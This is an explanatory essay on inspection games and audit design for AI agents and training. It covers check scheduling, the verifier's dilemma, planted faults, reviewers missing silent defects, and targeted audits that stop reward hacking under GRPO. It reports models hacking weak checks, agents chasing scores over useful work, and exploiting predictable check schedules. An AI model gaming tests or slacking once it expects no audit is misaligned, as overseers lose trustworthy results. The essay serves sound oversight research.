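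The violator in Dresher's game has an advantage because he can count inspections and violate safely once he has seen the last one. If he could not see whether the single inspection had been used, the inspector could reduce the value of the game from 1/3 to 0 by tossing a coin to choose between the two periods. The inspector could achieve the same by tossing a coin in each period separately, which also takes one inspection on average but sometimes takes two. Von Stengel similarly suggests that treaties could fix an overall frequency of inspections instead of a number. An office that gives its clerk exactly 100 audits a week should at least not tell drafters when the audits run out.

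### Random or scheduled inspections

Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2020) compared random and scheduled inspections of a firm whose quality depends on its past effort and changes only gradually. The firm wants a reputation for quality, and inspections reveal its quality to the public.

If inspections only have to motivate the firm, the best policy is to inspect at random, with the same probability at every moment. Under a fixed schedule, the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, when the next one is far off. The inspector would have to inspect often enough to motivate the firm even then. Random timing keeps the firm's motive equally strong throughout, so the inspector needs fewer inspections.

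If the inspector also values the information from inspections, regular inspections have an advantage. Suppose inspections happen every ten days on average. The latest result is then, on average, five days old if inspections follow a fixed schedule, but ten days old if their timing is completely random, because random timing bunches some inspections together and leaves long gaps between others. When both aims matter, the best policy can be to leave a firm alone for a while after each inspection and then inspect it at a random time.

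### When to check an AI agent during a long task

An AI agent that books a trip or edits an image may need dozens of steps. If it only makes honest mistakes, the user doesn't need surprise checks and can schedule them purely by their cost. But an early mistake can spoil every later step, so a check at the end may come too late.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use existing agents. Seven disliked being able to check only at the end. When something went wrong, they usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

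The model places checks to minimise the total expected time. Each step has some probability of being correct, and after the first error all later steps count as wrong. For each possible pair of consecutive checks, the model adds up the time to confirm the result, the expected time to find and correct an error, and the time to redo the spoiled steps. It works backwards from the end of the task, so it has already computed the best plan for the remaining steps when it reaches an earlier one.

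A rough version of the calculation shows what matters. If the user checks every d steps and each check takes C seconds, checking costs C/d per step. If a step goes wrong with a small probability q, the user has to inspect about half the interval to find the error and the agent has to redo about half. With r seconds to inspect and redo one step, this costs q × r × d/2 per step. The sum is smallest when

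d = √(2C / (q × r)).

In the image-editing example, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing it takes 10. With a 9% error rate per step, the user should check about every four steps. If the error rate falls to a quarter of that, the gap between checks only doubles. In Zhou and colleagues' exact calculation for a 16-step task, the user should check after nearly every step if each is at most 70% reliable, and only at the end if each is 99% reliable. If some steps are more error-prone than others, the user should concentrate checks around them.

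A study with 48 participants tested the model using a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's intermediate checks. The planted error was in the same place both times. One further trial contained no error.

Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because users had to consider only the most recent steps.

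These savings depend on how often the agent fails. The step reliabilities in the model imply an error in about two thirds of tasks, and six of the seven trials contained one. With a more reliable agent, users would more often make checks that found nothing. The experiment compared the model's schedule only with checking at the end. In simulations, the schedule did only slightly better than checking about as often at random steps. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the right number of checks rather than their exact positions.

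### Whether the gaps between checks should grow

Zhou and colleagues' users could ignore steps they had already confirmed, but someone who reviews a growing document may have to reread all of it, which makes later reviews more work. Luo and Ding (2026) study this case in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*. An agent writes a document in stages without fully knowing what the user wants, and drifts further from what the user wants with every stage since the last review. The user can make only a fixed number of reviews.

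Suppose the error in a stage equals the number of stages since the last review, and a task of six stages gets two reviews, the second at the end. Reviews after stages 3 and 6 leave gaps of three and three, with a total error of (1 + 2 + 3) × 2 = 12. Reviews after stages 2 and 6 leave gaps of two and four, with a total error of 3 + 10 = 13. Even gaps are therefore best if reviewing is free. But the first plan requires the user to read nine stages in all and the second only eight. If reading a stage costs more than one unit of error, the second plan is better. (Reviews also correct part of the existing error, which lowers both totals in proportion and so makes the second plan attractive at a lower reading cost.)

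Luo and Ding prove that when later reviews cost more, the gaps between reviews in the best schedule never shrink. If the cost rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very start. The result does not cover the time after the last review. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, checks also moved further apart towards the end when later checks took longer.

Luo and Ding then tested five ways to schedule three reviews over tasks with ten stages, as well as no review. In one study, a language model wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers from their titles and abstracts. In the other, it built ten web pages. Other language models played the human reviewer, who knew what the result should look like, and the judge, who scored the result from 1 to 10.

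| Reviews after stages | Related work: draft text read (tokens, or word pieces) | Related work: quality | Web pages: reading cost (sum of the stage numbers) | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 24 | 6.58 |

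Any three reviews were clearly better than none. For the related-work sections, the differences between the five schedules could be due to chance (standard errors 0.12 to 0.18), so the main advantage of early reviews was that they required less reading. For the web pages, three late reviews gave worse results than reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6, and required more than twice as much reading.

Luo and Ding present these results as support for their principle, but only the last schedule in the table violates it. The schedule they call uniform also follows the principle, because its gaps of two, three and three never shrink, and on the web pages it scored higher than the schedule with gaps of one, three and five. The experiments are therefore better evidence against leaving all reviews until late than for making the gaps grow. They also included no human reviewers, whose attention might drop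 on the third reading of the same draft.

All these schedules are predictable, which does no harm if the agent makes only honest mistakes. But a company that runs the agent and wants to save computing costs could have it work carefully until the last scheduled check and less carefully afterwards, like Dresher's violator once the inspections have run out. A customer who suspects this should keep at least one check for the finished work, or choose some of the check times at random.

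## What keeps checkers attentive, competent and honest?

An audit schedule works only if the checker examines the reports. But a clerk who approves a report without reading it saves the effort that the office pays $20 for. When nearly all reports are sound, her verdicts look much like those of a careful colleague.

### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists who study blockchains (public records that many computers maintain without a central authority) call this problem the verifier's dilemma. When nobody cheats, checkers have no incentive to check, but if they all stop checking, others gain an incentive to cheat.

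The dilemma arises in the system that *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) proposes for running AI models for blockchain users. A submitter runs the model and posts the result with a deposit. Other participants, the validators, have a fixed period to run the same model and challenge a false result. In a dispute, the two sides repeatedly halve the computation until they reach the first step on which they disagree, and the blockchain runs that step, which shows who is right. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. A challenge reliably exposes a false result, but validators must run the model themselves to know whether there is one to challenge.

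Let c be the cost of running the model once, S the submitter's deposit, and B what the submitter gains from a false result that nobody challenges. A validator earns W for a successful challenge and loses L if a false result stands.

| | Submitter cheats | Submitter is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Validator checks | Validator W − c, submitter −S | Validator −c, submitter −c |
| Validator does not check | Validator −L, submitter B | Validator 0, submitter −c |

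The honest submitter pays c because it has to run the model too. As in the basic inspection game, each side's probability must leave the other side indifferent. For the validator, this means

q × (W − c) + (1 − q) × (−c) = −q × L, so q* = c/(W + L).

For the submitter, it means

p × (−S) + (1 − p) × B = −c, so p* = (B + c)/(B + S).

Suppose a run costs $1, the deposit is $100, a false result earns the submitter $9, the reward is $30 and the validator's loss is $20. Submitters then cheat 2% of the time and validators check 9.2% of the time. Doubling the deposit reduces checking to 4.8% and leaves cheating at 2%. Raising the reward to $80 reduces cheating to 1%. No reward can bring cheating to zero, because validators would stop checking if there were nothing to find.

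Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove a general version in *It Takes Two*. Suppose checking takes effort, a checker can only answer "success" or "fail", and honest work always passes. Then no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the worker is always honest and the checker always checks. If all the work is honest, a diligent checker answers "success" every time, so a lazy one can give the same answers and collect the same payments without checking.

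Adding validators does not solve the problem, because the dilemma gives all of them the same reason to skip the check, and each can hope that another will do it. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten validators has a 50% chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest, and one is enough to stop a false result. That calculation treats the validators as independent, so it leaves out their shared reason to skip the check.

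### Planted faults

One remedy is to plant faults on purpose and pay checkers for finding them. A lazy checker who always answers "success" then misses the payments. If a share f of items contains a planted fault, and an attentive checker always finds it, checking pays when

f × reward ≥ c.

If the office plants a fault in 5% of its reports, it has to offer the clerk $400 for each one she finds. That comes to $20 a report on average, the same as paying her for every check, but she earns it only if she checks. She could also claim the bonus by calling every report faulty, so the office has to deduct something for each false alarm. Just over $21 is enough here.

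Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, use planted faults to motivate the people who check whether someone has trained a model as promised. They call this approach capture the flag. It keeps working however rare real cheating becomes, because the faults are planted whether or not anyone cheats.

Planted faults also let the office measure the detection probability d. If the clerk finds 15 of 20, her d is about 75% for faults of that kind. Airports test security staff this way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags. But the planted faults have to resemble real ones, or checkers will learn to spot the plants and overlook the real ones. The office must also keep a reliable list of the plants so it can remove any the clerk misses before the reports go out.

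### Random attention tests

An attention test asks the checker for something that only a person who has done the check would know. In opML, the submitter first publishes a hash of the result, a kind of scrambled fingerprint that doesn't reveal the result itself. Each validator combines the result it has computed with its own address and calculates another hash. If this number falls below a threshold, the validator has to respond. A validator who hasn't run the model cannot tell whether it has to respond, and it pays a penalty G if it should have done so and did not. Checking is always the better choice when

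(chance of having to respond) × G > c.

Submitters then have no reason to cheat. The condition doesn't depend on the cheating rate or the reward for catching a cheat, so it holds even when nobody cheats.

Attention tests cost money because validators must lock up funds for the penalty and pay a blockchain fee for each response. In Conway and colleagues' example, checking a result by running the model costs $0.001, a response costs $1, and locking up money costs 0.1% of the amount. The cheapest test then requires a response 0.1% of the time and carries a penalty of about $1. It adds $0.002 to each result, twice the cost of the check. With the same fees, a test for a $10 check would cost only $0.20, so attention tests suit expensive checks better.

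Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, designed a test for systems that process blockchain transactions elsewhere and post summaries. In some rounds, the blockchain picks one of N validators at random and asks for two numbers that only someone who has processed the transactions would have. Validators stay attentive if

c ≤ (chance of a test in each round / N) × penalty.

Lee assumes that running a validator costs $600 a month, or about $0.139 for each ten-minute round. With ten validators and a penalty of about $500, a test in 0.28% of rounds gives validators enough reason to check, which means each validator faces a test about once every 25 days. The required rate stays the same even if a cheating submitter can prevent tests of its own false results, because tests of honest results are enough on their own.

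For a random 5% of reports, an office could ask its clerk to enter a figure that appears only in the cited source, and charge her $400 if she cannot. However, a checker can pass such a test without working out the answer independently. One of ten validators could run the model and sell the result to the other nine, and all ten would pass.

### Rewards for agreement with independent checkers

Planted faults and attention tests require some way to determine the right answer. Where nobody trustworthy can determine it, a scheme can compare checkers' answers with each other, which economists call peer prediction. Paying checkers only for agreement fails when faults are rare, because two lazy checkers who always say "sound" agree every time.

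Zhao, Chen and Zhou therefore combine agreement with planted faults. Suppose a tenth of the reports contain a planted fault, a check costs $20, and two clerks check each report separately. The office pays each clerk $300 when both report a fault, nothing when both say "sound", and charges each $40 when they disagree. If the other clerk is careful and neither makes mistakes, a clerk can expect the following:

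| Clerk's behaviour | Average result per report |
|---|---|
| Checks and tells the truth | +$10 |
| Always says "sound" without checking | −$4 |
| Always reports a fault without checking | −$6 |

Honest checking is each clerk's best choice, even though the office never has to know which reports are faulty. But this depends on the other clerk being honest. If both always report a fault, each collects $300 a report. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the others are honest when they prove their main guarantees, then show how to design payments that withstand some collusion. They allow for checks that miss faults, as long as the probabilities are known.

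The checkers' mistakes must also be independent. Two copies of one language model will often give the same wrong answer. Different checkers can share a source of error too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of a human reviewer and a second AI model that rely on the same incorrect reference material.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

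Even a checker who wants to find faults misses a larger share of them when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task resembling baggage screening. People looked for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, and the researchers varied how often tools appeared. The last column below applies the miss rates to 1,000 images.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed | Missed per 1,000 images |
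|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

When the share of images with a tool was cut from 10% to 1%, the number of tools fell by nine tenths, but the number of misses fell by only about four fifths. In the office's notation, d falls as q falls, so the clerk catches a smaller share of errors when the drafter makes fewer of them. Some of the effect may come from haste, since Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer.

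Lijo's search model would also predict more misses when faults are rare, because a sensible searcher then gives up sooner. A higher miss rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, but it becomes a problem when an employer assumes that d stays the same in deciding how much checking to do. Planted faults can also help here, because they make faults more common for the checker.

### What people miss when they review AI output

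In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with advice from an AI. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one. The AI in that experiment only gave recommendations, whereas today's agents deliver finished work that the reviewer may never have seen in progress.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers of such work. Each of 36 people who knew Python completed six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic tests in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their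 own examples and question the agent before handing in the result.

The reviewers corrected only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident after failures as after successes, so asking how sure they were would have revealed little about whether they had corrected the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they corrected and 3.5 for those they missed.

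Beginner programmers corrected 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference must be the time it took to make the correction. On the tasks where they corrected the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by how much they typed could easily reward those who corrected fewer defects.

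A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between them. The second group is very small, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, but overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, an office that uses planted faults to keep clerks alert would need to plant them often.

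Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first solutions performed. Feedback or practice may have helped, but the experiment can't separate their effects because every group received feedback. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which probably made reviewers more likely to catch them. Reviewers of a reliable agent would see far fewer defects, and Wolfe's results suggest that they would miss a larger share of them.

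### How a reliable checker can erode skill

Lost skill takes much longer to rebuild than lost attention, which can return within minutes. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. The staff's skill fades without practice and training, which cost money.

The model uses a standard measure of detection, d′ (d-prime), which describes how far apart faulty and sound items appear to the reviewer, relative to the noise. Independent evidence adds up in its square:

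d′² = baseline + human skill + automated checker.

If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound items, they detect a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the faults, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The baseline of 0.25 represents what people can see without special training. With the baseline alone, d′ is 0.5 and reviewers miss 87% of the faults.

With the best of the three checkers that Gan and Gan compare, the organisation keeps skill worth only 0.48. The checker contributes 16, which brings d′² to 16.73, and the team detects 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, d′² drops to 0.73 and the staff detect 21.5%. The table shows the share of errors missed when each checker fails after working for a long time. All the figures come from simulations of the model, not from measurements of real organisations.

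| Automated checker | Human skill kept | Missed while the checker works | Missed when it first fails | Missed after 5 periods | Missed after 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 13.2% | 25.0% | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 8.9% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 25.4% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 0.7% | 78.5% | 37.4% | 28.5% |

The organisation in this model knowingly lets skill decline, even though it bears all the harm from errors, because a good checker leaves few errors for an extra unit of skill to catch. A better checker is a good investment on average but leaves little skill to fall back on when it fails. Averaged over working and failed periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. During failures alone, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%.

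This can be a bad trade-off if errors become more common when the checker fails, for example because the same software update causes both, or if someone could time bad work to coincide with a failure. An organisation can instead set a minimum detection rate for staff. In the illustration, requiring them to detect at least half the errors during any failure adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one.

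A promise to retrain people after a failure doesn't meet such a standard. If skill fades by 10% a period and training takes four periods to have an effect, the staff must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.37 times the skill they need. Tolerating more false alarms works faster. With the best checker, allowing false alarms on 20% of sound items raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, but creates much extra work.

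The result depends on the checker being a substitute for skill. A tool that makes expert interpretation more valuable could have the opposite effect. Gan and Gan suggest testing people on planted errors with and without the checker, to show how much the person and the checker each contribute. But even a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could not reliably show the loss of skill from one period to the next.

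Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In his model, professionals learn only from cases that they work through themselves and in which the AI fails. Let h be the share of cases they work through, π the AI's failure rate, φ the skill gained from each failure and γ the rate at which skill fades in the remaining cases. Skill stays constant when gains and losses balance:

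h × φ × π = (1 − h) × γ, so h = γ/(φ × π + γ).

As failures become rarer, the necessary share of hands-on work rises. Bauer's figures for radiology, with a 10% failure rate, imply that radiologists must work through 92% of cases themselves. If the failure rate fell to 1% and nothing else changed, the share would be 99%, leaving almost nothing to delegate. This result depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures in live work. Training on planted faults or old cases would avoid the need for so much hands-on work. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calibrated the model to published figures but did not test it.

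The closest real evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or in effort may also have contributed, and Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the decline.

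Some regulators require practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Operators also take an annual operating test. An office could copy this by having clerks check some reports without AI help and by testing the clerks on planted faults. The right amount of practice would depend on how fast their skill fades.

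### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

A skilled and attentive auditor may still have a reason to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform in a two-year trial of 473 plants, published in 2013. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

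Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the reform were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

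Audits were mandatory for plants in both groups, so the audit probability p was the same. The reform raised the chance that an audit would reveal a violation to the regulator, and that was enough to change the plants' behavior. The trial tested the measures as a package, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment remove the auditor's reason to please the plant. Repeat measurements guard against auditors inventing readings to save effort, which they could do even with no client to please.

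A company that sells AI output and commissions its own evaluation is in the same position as a plant under the old system. Its customers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators at random and repeats some of their tests.

### Do firms buy enough checking?

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that firms will increasingly use AI output that nobody has verified, because the cost of automating a task falls quickly as AI improves, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Suppose a report once cost $200 to draft and now costs $2, while checking it still costs $20. Checking has gone from 9% of the total cost to 91%, and a firm that skips it can produce 11 times as many reports for the same money.

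A firm can profit from skipping checks even when this does more harm than good, because it keeps the savings while others bear part of the loss. Like a clerk who bears only part of the loss, it skips checks at error rates that would justify them if it counted the whole loss.

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the shortage of checkers to get worse, because AI takes over the junior work through which people become experts. Their argument is weaker where verification can become cheaper, as with software that a program can test. But if the cheaper checks are weak, the firm also learns less from each one.

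*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds that owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. In its model of a whole economy, each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and chasing a score, for example by passing tests without solving the problem. The agent gives weight to both the firm's profit and the score, so it does more useful work when such work is more profitable. A loss that hits every firm becomes more likely as the agents together divert more capacity to the score.

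Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests. Verification at intensity s multiplies the weight that the agent gives to the score by e^(−s) and costs an amount proportional to s², so each further increase in s reduces that weight by less and costs more. Each owner takes wages as given, but when all firms verify more, useful AI work expands, firms compete harder for the same workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so agents move some capacity back to raising the score, and verification achieves less than each owner expected. If there were no common loss, owners would buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would raise welfare.

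The common loss works in the other direction, because an owner ignores the protection that verification gives to other firms. Either effect can be larger, so extra verification may or may not raise welfare. But Pinter finds that welfare rises if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification, because useful output stays about the same at first, while agents divert less and the common loss becomes less likely.

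Pinter's model deals with agents that pursue the wrong goal, while Catalini, Hui and Wu's argument also covers honest errors that harm customers. The wage effect in Pinter's model arises only when a whole economy verifies more, so it gives a single office no reason to check less.

The software company that He and colleagues studied shows how a shortage of checkers can affect a firm. By their figures, for every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had 310 by April 2026. The number that people reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, but the number that went through without human review rose from 11 to about 99. Each reviewer handled nearly 60% more pull requests but wrote comments on only about 11% more.

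This fits Catalini, Hui and Wu's prediction that output will outgrow human verification, but it does not show that the company checked too little, since developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. Because of the order to double output, the company's mix of AI work and checking may also differ from the one that Pinter's profit-seeking owners would choose. Judging whether the company should have moved money from writing code to reviewing it would require knowing how many defects the unreviewed changes contained and how much of the damage fell on its customers.

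## Do audits and penalties work on a model while it is being trained?

During training, an audit that lowers the reward for a faulty output also makes similar outputs less likely later, even if the model does not expect an audit or know that audits exist. The reviewers in the last section examined finished work, so finding a fault changed only the item they were reviewing.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behavior more probable. The arithmetic of deterrence still applies, at least roughly. Training makes a fault more common if it earns more reward on average than honest work, after counting the audits, and rarer if it earns less. The threshold is the same audit rate, g/(g + F), that a calculating drafter would work out.

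But training responds only to rewards that the algorithm has assigned. A penalty therefore cannot discourage a kind of fault that the model has never produced, whereas a law can deter someone who has never broken it. The developer does have an advantage over the office, because it can commit to an audit rate with no extra effort. A training program set to audit a third of all outputs will keep doing so however few faults it finds.

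### An auditor that is also in training

The commitment problem returns if the auditor is also a model being trained. Agarwal and colleagues study a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to send each answer for a thorough review. They train both because a solver can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed auditor.

The solver receives a reward r_A if its answer passes review or isn't reviewed, and a lower reward r_M if a review finds a fault. A bad answer also earns the solver a bonus Ω (omega), because ordinary training can favour a plausible-sounding answer over an honest "I don't know". The auditor receives r_catch for exposing a bad answer, loses r_fp if the answer turns out to be sound, and loses another r_audit for every review.

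As in the inspection game, each side's probability must leave the other indifferent:

p × (r_A − r_M) = Ω, so p* = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

q × r_catch = (1 − q) × r_fp + r_audit, so q* = (r_audit + r_fp)/(r_catch + r_fp).

With the office's numbers (a bonus of 50, a gap of 500 between r_A and r_M, a reward of 500 for a catch, a deduction of 20 for a review and no penalty for a false alarm), these formulas give the same audit rate of 10% and violation rate of 4% as before. Punishing the solver more heavily reduces auditing but not violations, as Tsebelis argued about the police. However, the developer also sets the auditor's rewards, and raising r_catch from 500 to 5,000 cuts the violation rate to 0.4%. An office can't do the same because it can't choose how much a faulty report costs it.

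Agarwal and colleagues also allow for mistakes in reviews, which raise the necessary audit rate, as in the office example. If reviews reject enough answers even when the solver behaves well, and the auditor is rewarded enough for each rejection, auditing everything becomes an equilibrium.

In theory, the developer can put the equilibrium anywhere by choosing the rewards, but the two models may never reach it. Each changes gradually in response to the other, and Agarwal and colleagues find that they do not in general converge to the equilibrium. There may not even be settings of the two models that produce it. The developer's preferred outcome, good answers without any reviews, is not an equilibrium, because once reviews stop, the bonus Ω leads the solver to give bad answers again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to keep the models close to that outcome.

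### What changing the rewards achieved

In the main experiment, the solver either wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor then either accepted the program or wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail. Both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small and now old coding model.

In each of 80 rounds, a controller picked one of eight reward tables, used it to train the solver and then the auditor, and scored the pair on other problems. The pair scored 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for an error that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an undetected error. The controller picked tables by Thompson sampling, favouring those that had scored well recently while still trying those it had used less.

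| Training | Wrong programs as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed reward for right or wrong | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed table of detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% below the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the model wrote wrong programs for 56.75% of 400 tasks with changing rewards, compared with 84% with the fixed right-or-wrong reward, a 32% relative reduction.

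The improvement on LiveCodeBench came from answering less often. The solver trained on the fixed reward got 84% of the tasks wrong, so it can have solved at most 16%. The solver trained on changing rewards solved fewer, so it must have declined or failed to finish more than 27% of them. By Agarwal and colleagues' scoring, it did worse there than the untrained model, even though the answers it gave were more reliable. They suggest that it had learned when to decline by training on problems of a different difficulty.

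They trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck. The experiment also provides little evidence about scarce audits, because the training program ran the full tests on every solution to compute the rewards. For cases where strong checks take a lot of resources, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, so that the judge could still find the solver's errors if the auditor never flagged anything.

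### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, do limit the number of strong checks. They use a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same problem and the algorithm compares them with each other. Its steps are:

1. A weak check scores each response.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score.
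3. It usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. It makes responses with a positive result, called the advantage, more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

One of the two tasks uses programming problems from the website LeetCode, with 16 responses to each problem. A program that passes the weak check scores 3.5, and one that runs but fails scores 0.5. A hack is a response that passes by interfering with the check instead of solving the problem. The strong check runs the full set of tests, which exposes these hacks.

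The same hack can receive a strong push or none, depending on how many other responses in its group pass:

| Responses that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of each pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

If every response in a group passes, they all have the average score and the algorithm learns nothing from the group. If a single hack passes and 15 honest attempts fail, training reinforces the hack very strongly. A strong check therefore helps most in groups with few passes, provided that hacks make up at least as large a share of the passes there as in other groups.

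### Which passes to check and what a caught hack receives

Li and colleagues use a rule they call low-pass budgeted auditing. They sort the groups by number of passes and check every pass in each group, starting with the group that has the fewest, until they have checked a third of all passes. If checking a whole group would exceed that limit, they check it with a probability that keeps the average number of checks at a third of all passes.

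A caught hack could simply receive 0.5, like any other failure. But in a group where all the passes are hacks, every response would then score 0.5, and the group would have no effect on the model. Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack a score as far below failure as a pass is above it:

0.5 − (3.5 − 0.5) = −2.5.

In a group of four hacks and 12 failures, the average reward before the audit is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 points above average and each failure is 0.75 below. After the audit, the average is −0.25, with each hack 2.25 points below it and each failure 0.75 above, so the audit exactly reverses the training push on each output.

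If audits fall at random on a share p of all passes, a hack earns an average of

(1 − p) × 3.5 + p × (−2.5) = 3.5 − 6p.

A hack's average reward falls below the 0.5 for an honest failure only if the audit probability p exceeds 50%. The formula g/(g + F) gives the same threshold, because the penalty F always equals the gain g (both are 3 points here). If a third of passes are audited, a hack still earns about 1.5 on average, one point more than an honest failure. So on this calculation, randomly auditing a third of passes should fail to deter hacking.

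Targeted audits can succeed on the same budget as random ones. Suppose a batch has one group with four passes and another with 12, and every pass is a hack. The hacks' advantages add up to 6.7 in each group, or 13.4 together. Giving each group a one-in-three chance of being audited takes 5.3 checks on average and lowers the total to 4.5 on average, so training still favours hacking. If the developer checks the smaller group first, four checks reverse its total to −6.7, and the remaining 1.3 lower the other group's total to about 5.2. The combined total is then −1.5, so training works against hacking.

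This resembles the office that audited half its reports heavily because it could not audit all of them enough, but it works for a different reason. The office's drafters knew which half to be honest about, whereas a model's settings affect its responses to every problem, so discouraging hacks on some problems can also reduce them on others.

### Targeted and random audits compared

For the LeetCode task, Li and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, that produced hacks in about 24% of its responses. They trained it for 40 more steps under each rule. For most rules, they did three runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

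| Passes checked | Share checked | Score of a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 53% (one run) |
| Single responses at random | 33% | −2.5 | 46%, 50%, 56% |
| Whole groups in random order | 33% | −2.5 | 36%, 52%, 45% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 33% | −2.5 | 0.1%, 0.0%, 0.2% |
| All | 100% | 0.5 | 21%, 1.4%, 8.4% |
| All | 100% | −2.5 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

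Targeted audits nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps, while random ones left it far above where it had started. The targeted rule also used about half as many strong checks as auditing random groups, because the budget is a share of the passes and there were fewer passes to check once hacking had nearly stopped.

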